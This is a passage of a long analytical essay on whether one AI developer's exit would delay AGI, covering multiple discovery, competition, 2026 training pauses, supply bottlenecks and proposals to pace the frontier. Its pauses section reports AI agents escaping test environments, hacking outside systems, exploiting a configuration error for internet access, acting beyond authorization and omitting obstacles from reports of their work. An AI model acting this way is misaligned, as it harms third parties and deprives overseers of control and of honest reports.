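Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance would produce similar numbers. Imagine that 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, two people will grab the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15, but nobody will touch 368 apples. So multiple discoveries can be frequent even if people miss more than a third of the discoveries within reach, at least for a while.

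The same reasoning shows when one developer's exit would matter. If an average of λ developers would find a given method independently, the chance that nobody finds it is e^−λ (e is about 2.718). With four equally good developers and λ = 2, that chance is 14%. If one leaves, λ falls to 1.5 and the chance rises to 22%. But real developers look where others have succeeded, so they duplicate each other's work more than this calculation suggests.

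The telephone is a good test of the argument from multiple discovery. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on their telephone designs at the US Patent Office on the same day, 14 February 1876. Without Bell, the telephone would almost certainly have arrived at about the same time. The telegraph industry already had most of the components, and an inventor needed only one assistant and a modest budget, so nobody could have stopped everyone who might have built one. AGI is similar in that the basic methods are public, but only a few organizations can afford to try, so a handful of decisions could stop them all.

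Any list of past inventions also has a gap, because it can't include the ones nobody made. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is meant to cover those too. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If AGI is possible, it is surely one of these. But the conjecture gives no date, so a technology that people have avoided for fifty years doesn't refute it, and it is of little use to a company deciding what to do this decade.

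### When competition selects a technology

Historians who reject determinism often say that technology only opens a door, and people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička attributes this view to Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016). Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, replied in a 2025 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through." Groups can ignore a new technology as long as everyone else does, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group.

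Milner and Solstad found evidence for part of this in *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of how states adopted technology over two centuries. They argue that competition between states speeds up adoption because leaders fear attack or coercion by better-equipped countries. But their evidence is about adopting inventions that mostly came from abroad, and a state that adopts a technology quickly may not be able to invent it.

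Dafoe's mechanism requires contact between groups and an advantage large enough to matter. Isolated societies can go without a useful technology for centuries. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but, as far as we know, never on carts. *No True Scotland*, an essay on premodern societies that took surprising technological paths, uses such cases to argue that more paths are viable than we tend to assume. It also considers the objection that these cases may have little relevance to the modern world. That objection is strong for AI, because companies and governments everywhere learn of a new model on the day it comes out.

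Competition also explains outcomes better over long periods and large populations. It may explain why nearly every country eventually built railways, but it is a poor guide to who built them in a particular decade. The claim that AGI will arrive on nearly the same date without one company concerns a short period and a few rivals, so general arguments about competition support it less than evidence about those rivals does.

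### Technologies that people held back

Grace lists technologies that people restrained or abandoned even though someone had a reason to pursue them, including nuclear power, geoengineering, gene drives, and human cloning and genetic modification. From the 1970s until the 2000s, US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, an infection that kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. Grace finds human genetic modification especially notable because it might make a country more competitive, yet hardly anyone pursues it, even without a treaty.

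Human cloning is probably the clearest case of people not soon building what they can, even when many laboratories have most of the skills. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and researchers in Shanghai announced two cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human.

The cloning case is much less useful as a precedent for AGI. A cloned child would give a company or an army no advantage, so Dafoe's mechanism doesn't apply. Attempts would also fail often, and the failures would be visible and horrifying, whereas AI developers can sell each step towards AGI. Genetic enhancement is a better counterexample to Dafoe because it might give a country an advantage. But that advantage would take at least twenty years to appear, while a better language model can earn money within a week.

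In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether people can lose a technology they already have. They drew on interviews with American weapons designers, who relied heavily on judgement learned from colleagues and through testing. They argued that much of this judgement would disappear if designing stopped for a generation. As evidence, they pointed out that later nuclear powers usually took longer than the United States to build a bomb, despite knowing that it was possible. Britain needed more than five years, from January 1947 to October 1952, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

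AI developers' tacit knowledge, like that of weapons designers, would fade if everyone stopped for long enough. But if only one company closed, its staff could take their knowledge to competitors. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is therefore a reason to think that a general halt could last, but not that one company's exit would matter. AI also differs from weapons design in that anyone who has a trained model's weights can copy them exactly, whereas a retired designer's judgement is hard to copy.

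### Who gains from calling AGI inevitable

The AI Now Institute thinks AGI gets a "veneer of inevitability" from the claim that if one company doesn't build it, another will. It thinks this claim helps companies raise money and gives governments an excuse not to regulate the AI that already affects people.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024: *The Intelligence Age*, a short piece by OpenAI's Sam Altman, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which is about ten times as long. He finds that both men say they are not prophets before making sweeping predictions, present AGI as the next stage of history, admit risks without changing their conclusions, and make companies like theirs seem indispensable without discussing their commercial interests. Altman, for example, sums up decades of research, investment and failed alternatives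 as "deep learning worked".

The comparison is convincing about Altman's view of history but less so about Amodei's. Barkett's evidence that Amodei believes in destiny is a passage about democracy and Enlightenment values, not about whether someone will build AGI. Amodei thinks humanity was already moving towards those values, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency." Barkett also concedes that investors and regulators give executives ordinary reasons to write this way, and that his method can't show whether readers believed what the executives wrote.

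*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that confident forecasts of transformative AI depend on beliefs about history that technical expertise cannot settle. Such forecasts have a mixed record. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams extended the growth in coal output to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have also relied on growth curves. Theodore Modis, who argues that growth always levels off, estimated in 2005 that internet use would settle at about 72%, but it is now about 92% in the United States.

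They are right that forecasters have to defend these beliefs. But the claim that rivals would replace one company requires only a few competitors that are nearly as good and want to continue, not technology that grows exponentially forever.

The reply to all these critics, as to O'Sullivan, is that a self-serving claim can be true. Outsiders can check much of what AI companies say about their rivals, and measurements from Epoch AI and others mostly support it. Motive is a better reason for doubt when outsiders can't check the claim, as when a company says privately that it would take more care than its competitors.

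Fisher and Severini make another point that this reply doesn't answer. If AGI does become inevitable, they argue, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Each invests because it expects the others to, and their combined investment then makes the belief true. Jedlička compares such beliefs to a bank run, in which customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. The danger is real while the customers believe in it, but something that changes their expectations, such as a government guarantee, can end it. The claim that rivals will carry on could likewise be true because the rivals believe it, and could stop being true if their expectations changed.

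A company that persuades the public that AGI is coming may also provoke resistance that delays it. Jedlička criticizes scenarios in which society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition, because people who expect a technology to ruin their lives often organize against it.

### Whether being replaceable justifies taking part

Suppose the argument succeeds, and the exit of one company would make little difference to when AGI arrives. It doesn't follow that the company is right to help build it. That conclusion needs several more premises:

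- The company does some good by taking part that its replacement wouldn't, for example by being more careful or by sharing safety research.
- That good outweighs the harm it adds, including any time its exit would have gained and any extra pressure it puts on other developers.
- Its staff and money couldn't do more good elsewhere.
- No moral rule forbids contributing to a dangerous project that would go ahead anyway.

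The second premise is harder to meet than it looks. If losing a company would delay AGI by six weeks to 14 months, its participation gives the world that much less time to prepare. In the race model, adding a fifth team also raises the risk of disaster from 75% to 80% when enmity is highest and no team knows any team's capability. The company would have to be careful enough to make up for both the lost time and the added risk.

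Philosophers have long argued about the last premise. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes the work, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the post. If only consequences matter, it seems he must accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored people's connection to their own actions, and that George could reasonably refuse even though the research would then go somewhat faster. George could also justify taking the job more easily than an AI developer could justify its work, because he would slow the research down, while an AI company has to push the frontier forward to stay at it.

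Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can each truthfully say that the other two would carry on without it. If all three use this to justify continuing, they may together cause a race that none of them would have chosen. A company that defends its work by saying its rivals won't stop therefore has a particular reason to support an agreement under which they would stop.

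## What happened when leading companies stopped or stumbled

No leading developer has shut down permanently since GPT-4 came out, so the claim that rivals would replace one that did has never been tested directly. But several companies have lost their leaders, released a disappointing model or paused part of their training. These interruptions give some idea of how rivals behave and how quickly a company recovers, though most were too short to show whether rivals slow down when a leading company stops.

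### OpenAI's crisis of 2023

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and Greg Brockman quit the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered both men a new AI unit to lead. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

Anthropic released Claude 2.1 during the dispute, and Google announced its first Gemini models two weeks after it ended. GPT-4 still kept the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for another three months.

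The letter in which OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft is more informative than the outcome. If they had left, Microsoft would have employed most of the people who built GPT-4, and it already had a licence to OpenAI's models and the data centres that trained them. OpenAI could then have collapsed with very little effect on when AGI arrives. But signing the letter was also a way to put pressure on the board, so we don't know how many people would have left.

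Many senior people did leave the following year. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman returns after three months of leave* lists the departures of the chief technology officer, the research chief, a co-founder and the vice president of research and safety, among others. Another co-founder, John Schulman, and the former safety leader Jan Leike went to Anthropic. During the same period, OpenAI released its first reasoning models and regained the ECI record. Some of those who left had probably worked on those models, so any damage from their departure would have appeared later, but OpenAI also held the record for most of the next year and a half.

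### Meta after Llama 4

Meta released its first Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. Llama 4 Maverick was more than 11 ECI points behind the record. Meta had entered a specially tuned version of Maverick in Arena's ranking of user votes, where it came second, but the downloadable version ranked far lower. Meta postponed the largest model in the series. In June it agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, came to run Meta's AI work.

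Muse Spark, the first model from Meta's rebuilt organization, came out on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among AI developers, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Google.

According to Epoch AI, frontier AI capabilities kept improving at their usual pace while Meta rebuilt. This is weak evidence about what would happen if a leader dropped out, because Meta wasn't leading. Meta's recovery is more relevant. It was a rich company that went from far behind to near the front in 17 months, so more companies can become capable of replacing a leader.

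### The pauses of August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies' systems, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organizations during tests.

OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the pause on 18 August, reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did other research and product work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

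OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it restarted the run on 28 August, so the pause lasted at most about six weeks. The run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI could release the version it already had. GPT-6 Astra came out six days after the restart.

OpenAI had also delayed parts of Astra's development because the model might be capable of serious cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models for that reason. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that promise in February 2026. Its new policy doesn't require a pause when a competitor is close behind.

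Anthropic paused some of its training that summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which it published on 31 August, says that the company stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped again on about 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This broader pause covered training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause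 over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI disclosed this three weeks later.

OpenAI released three models during the 11 days when it wasn't training its best ones, so customers would hardly have noticed the pause from the release schedule. The company lists GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September.

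OpenAI cancelled one important model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of what it had found in internal tests, according to *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and released its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better Astra.

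The replacement may share one of the faults. In passages Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. We can't tell whether GPT-6.1 was worse. The release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and competition may have limited how long OpenAI was willing to wait.

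| Date in 2026 | What stopped or resumed | Notable releases |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks; Anthropic pauses higher-risk environments for several weeks | Grok 4.6 (12 August) |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest reinforcement learning run | |
| 1–3 September | | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | |
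| 22 September | | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| 28–30 September | News that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon (restricted access) |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | |
| 26 October | | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| By 17 November | | Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

### Whether the frontier slowed down

Rivals passed GPT-6 Astra on several tests before OpenAI replaced it. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, compared with 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2 also beat Astra on a programming test, 69.9% to 65.5%. At least on these tests, OpenAI's cancelled release didn't stop the best scores from rising.

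The broader indexes don't show a slowdown either. In early September, Artificial Analysis had Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first at 53. By mid-November, Fable 5.2 led with 65, PYMNTS reports. The top score therefore rose 12 points in about ten weeks, while OpenAI's previous step, from GPT-5.6 Sol in July to Astra, was 6 points in eight weeks. These figures are too rough to establish that progress sped up, because Artificial Analysis revises its index. Within a few days in September, it published Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol first as 4 points and then as 6.

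*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports scores on Epoch AI's index of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 166 for GPT-6 Astra, a gain of 4 points when the usual trend would have produced about 2. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places. Hong (2026) tried both on Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch has also changed how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), which is a reason to compare scores only within one edition.

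The evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra is mixed. OpenAI says it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Zvi noticed a huge jump on a test of how fast the model can train a small language model, but a slight decline on some biology tests. He thinks there are too few results on OpenAI's version of the ECI to tell whether the model is on trend or above it.

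More importantly, none of these measures could have detected the pauses. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. At 14 ECI points a year, stopping all progress everywhere for that long would have held back the index by about one point. The 90% interval for one well-tested model, OpenAI's o1, is almost three points wide. A pause at one company would be even harder to see, because another company can set the next record.

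The delay also takes months to show up in public releases. Developers had done most of the training for the September models before or during the summer. GPT-6.2 Astra may have come from the run that OpenAI held back until 28 August, but the company hasn't confirmed this. If so, the model might have been ready up to six weeks earlier without the delay. Even then, the 11 weeks between the two Astra models wouldn't look unusual, since OpenAI took about as long between GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6.

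The safeguards OpenAI added could delay it more than the two-week pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If an entire training run had that level of monitoring, the same chips would do about 17% less training. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so making up the difference would take about six weeks. The actual delay is probably shorter because OpenAI doesn't monitor all of its training this way.

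The pauses weaken the strongest version of the argument from competition, that no company can stop even briefly without losing out to its rivals. OpenAI stopped twice with rivals close behind, and by November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, Bloomberg reports, although it had postponed its stock market listing until 2027. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since called for the whole industry to slow down. But a year-long pause may be harder to withstand than an 11-day one, because OpenAI had models ready to sell during the pause and would run out of them in a longer one.

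### What a real test would require

To measure the replacement delay, one of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would have to stop all work on new frontier models, including pretraining and internal research, while the others continued. The stop would also have to last long after that company released its last finished model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training, so Anthropic wasn't an unaffected rival.

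To measure the effect of a company stopping or stumbling, someone would have to forecast beforehand how the best models would score on a fixed set of tests if the company stayed in the field. They would also need access to unreleased models, because a company could fall behind or pull ahead internally for months without any change in the public scores. Zvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's model that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

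Even a well-designed test would be slow. If losing the leader slowed everyone else by 30%, the frontier would fall 4.2 ECI points a year behind its trend, and the shortfall would take about eight months to match the width of o1's interval. If the others slowed by 10%, that would take two years. By then, unrelated changes in spending or training methods could have moved the trend.

The reason the company stopped would also matter, since rivals would probably gain more of its staff and chips from a bankruptcy than from a halt on safety grounds. A bankruptcy is probably the more likely of the two, but a company considering a safety halt would learn much less from one than it needs to know.

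## What could slow every company at once

Having several rival developers protects progress against the loss of any one of them, but not against an event or limit that slows them all at once. Backup generators have the same weakness. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had 13 of them in March 2011, and the tsunami left only one able to supply power.

Suppose five companies are trying to build AGI, and each has a 50% chance of failing for reasons of its own. All five fail with probability 0.5^5, or about 3%. If there is also a 20% chance of a common cause that stops them all, the chance that nobody succeeds rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 22%. With ten companies, it would still be just over 20%. These numbers are invented, but once there are several capable developers, common causes account for most of the remaining risk to progress, and adding more companies hardly reduces that risk.

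In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that each of several shocks would prevent AI from doing nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. Their estimates were 30% for war, 30% for regulation, 10% for a pandemic, 10% for a delay caused by AI itself (perhaps by warning people to slow down) and 5% for a severe depression. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 38%.

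So they thought a common cause would more likely than not prevent AGI, although their figures are guesses and by "prevent" they mean only that AGI would not arrive by 2043. Their most useful prediction is that war and regulation would become more likely as AGI approached, because foreign governments would fear losing power and workers would fear losing their jobs.

### Chips, memory and power

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the main AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. Amazon and Google are developing their own chips to rely less on Nvidia, as Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) notes, but they still rely on TSMC to make them. In 2021, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips.

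After a powerful earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours. A war or blockade would be far worse, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and TSMC's factories need constant supplies of electricity, chemicals and parts. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but moving a design to another company's process usually takes a year or more, and they couldn't quickly match TSMC's volume. TSMC's first advanced factory in Arizona took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production.

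These factories print the finest patterns on a chip with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines, and it ships a few dozen a year. If ASML stopped, chipmakers could keep using their existing machines while spare parts lasted, so output would stop growing before it fell. Replacing ASML would probably take longer than replacing any other supplier. It shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with the technology only around 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype, which might produce working chips between 2028 and 2030.

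AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. A war in Korea could cut off most of the supply. If only one of the three stopped production, the others could expand, but new production can take a long time to pass customers' tests. Samsung announced a 12-layer version in February 2024 and, according to press reports, passed Nvidia's tests for it only in September 2025.

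Electric power is much less concentrated. Many utilities supply data centres in different regions, so a blackout would affect only a few sites. Power is more likely to limit how fast companies expand. Three manufacturers make most of the world's large gas turbines, and by 2025 some buyers faced waits of several years. Companies can partly work around such a shortage with solar panels, batteries or smaller generators, though these cost more or take up more land.

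A halt in chip production would slow AI progress without stopping it, because companies would still have the chips they had already bought. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI says quarterly sales do, a year without new chips would leave the industry with 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. Developers could still improve their methods and train bigger models by taking chips away from other uses. A five-year halt would be far more severe, leaving the industry with about 1% of the computing power it had expected.

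### Whether supply can keep up until 2030

Even without a disaster, every developer could run into the same limits on growth. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimates the largest training run that each of four such limits would allow by the end of the decade.

| Limit | Largest training run in 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
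| Training data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Delays inside the network and between chips | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and Google DeepMind later used that figure in its own planning. Power looked like the tightest limit. The main obstacles to chip production were memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory.

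The estimate still looks reasonable. Grok 4's training run in 2025 used about 5×10^26 FLOP, so reaching 2×10^29 by the end of 2030 requires a 400-fold increase. That is about threefold growth a year, and training compute has been growing fivefold a year. But the power requirement now looks harder to meet. In 2025, Epoch and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, estimated that the largest run in 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one. The 2024 study projected that a single site would get between 1 and 5 gigawatts, so a company would probably have to spread such a run over several sites.

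There is little sign of a physical limit in the near future. METR spent about 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and found no convincing evidence of significant bottlenecks in computing power, data or algorithmic progress over the next 12 months, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR added that its view had changed during the assessment and that it might have missed some bottlenecks. It also reviewed only Anthropic, and a single company can overcome an industry-wide shortage by outbidding others.

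### What would happen if investors withdrew

Companies can lose funding much faster than chip factories can close. Világgazdaság reports that AI-related borrowing passed $500 billion in 2026. The largest cloud companies borrowed $279 billion of that, more than two and a half times their total for 2025. Lenders have grown warier of the weaker borrowers. Over three months, the premium for the risk of default rose by 5.57 percentage points for the cloud company CoreWeave and by 1.78 points for Oracle.

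If AI companies ran short of money, training would be among the first things they cut. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, but only 27% of that went to serving paying customers. The rest went to training, research, free users and other uses. A company short of cash would try to keep serving paying customers, because that brings in revenue now, and cut work that might bring in revenue later.

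OpenAI is more exposed. The Hungarian paper cites a report in The Information that OpenAI could spend $45 billion more cash this year than it takes in, on expected revenue of $35 billion. That implies spending of roughly $80 billion, which OpenAI would have to cut by more than half to live within its revenue.

Progress would slow if investors merely stopped increasing their spending. Training compute would then grow only as fast as chips improved for the same money, about 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. If training methods still became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold. On the scaling formula used earlier, halving the part of a model's error that training can remove would take about 31 months instead of 17.

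The companies also depend on each other's spending, so trouble at one can spread to the others. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Oracle has borrowed to build data centres for OpenAI. If OpenAI couldn't pay for them, Oracle's lenders would be at risk, and might demand more from every other AI borrower. Smaller events can also shake investors' confidence. According to Zvi, when Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026, the market fell so far that President Trump reinstated him.

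Still, a funding crash would not affect every company equally. Google and Meta earn large profits from advertising and could keep training models if their shareholders let them. Creditors of bankrupt companies would rent or sell their chips cheaply. After the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, other companies used the fibre-optic cable that failed firms had laid. A similar crash in AI might delay AGI by a few years but make computing power affordable for more developers.

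### Calls to slow down together

Developers could also slow down on purpose. A pause by one company leaves its rivals free to continue, but a rule covering all of them would slow every company at once. Anthropic has said that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier work (Scientific American). An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and Amodei used the phrase two months later.

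Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, distinguished pacing from stopping. Companies would keep training models, but would take enough time to make them safe and to let outsiders check. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argued, even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

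1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Of the three steps, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) notes that this commitment is credible because Anthropic gives something up to make it, while the other two steps would also bind its competitors. The article adds that in any other industry, rivals who agreed on how fast to improve their products would be called a cartel. Antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Amodei asked for a waiver. *How to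 Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Restricting output would suit companies that are already ahead, which is a reason to have a government set the limits but doesn't show whether the safety problem is real.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon supported the proposal, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China. A few days before the essay came out, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

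On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast a company can improve its models.

### Where things stood in November and December 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into what the word means.

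The clearest result was an agreement between the two leaders, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That could matter a great deal in a crisis, but it wouldn't slow anyone's research. The same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his term for AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). His government had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The two leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

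In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei calls for American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI systems can build their successors and pace the frontier as a whole. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wants a new frontier model to wait 60 to 90 days before it can help build the next one. Anthropic's own rule is a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work.

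Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, though smaller experiments continued (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)). Hours after the essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. Meanwhile, Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

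In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports most of the proposed law but doubts it would have much effect. A company could write a risk report that met the rules but revealed little, and developers have already narrowed their promise of employee-like access because they want to protect trade secrets. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan relies on a regulator but nobody has made that regulator trustworthy.

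By early December, most leading developers had said they would accept some joint restraint, but neither government had imposed it. That could change, since Trump's term ends in January 2029 and an AP-NORC poll in October found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). Other countries could also apply pressure. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a proposal for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to let into their markets only AI companies that pass common safety tests.

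### How many parties would have to agree

Every model to top Epoch's index since 2023 has come from an American company, so the United States could slow the whole frontier by itself, at least for a while. Bessent objects that China would then take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is less likely than it sounds, because Chinese developers get much of their speed from following closely behind American ones. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow.

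Cutting computing power might also set the leaders back less than people expect. If training compute normally grows fivefold a year, a company that gave up half its chips would fall about five months behind its previous path. That would use up most of a six-month lead if Chinese developers continued at full speed, but they would have less to copy from the leaders, and they are short of chips. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement and probably stay ahead.

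This argument works for a modest slowdown, but not for a long halt. If American companies stopped completely, Chinese ones would eventually pass them even without anyone to follow, perhaps after a little over a year by ChinaTalk's estimate. A longer halt would need China's consent. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, suggests when a country in second place might agree. In its model, a greater fear of losing control of AI stops that country from sprinting while the leader pauses, but cutting off its chips doesn't. Statements that the winner takes everything make agreement harder because they raise the value of cheating.

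### Verifying a slowdown by counting chips

Each side would also have to know that the other was complying. Nobody outside a data centre can see how quickly AI is improving itself, but large numbers of chips are hard to hide. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 145,000 Nvidia H100 chips 100 days, assuming they ran at 40% of their maximum speed. The chips, their supporting electronics and cooling would draw roughly 200 megawatts. A secret project with 5,000 chips would need about eight years for the same run.

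In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check compliance in three steps:

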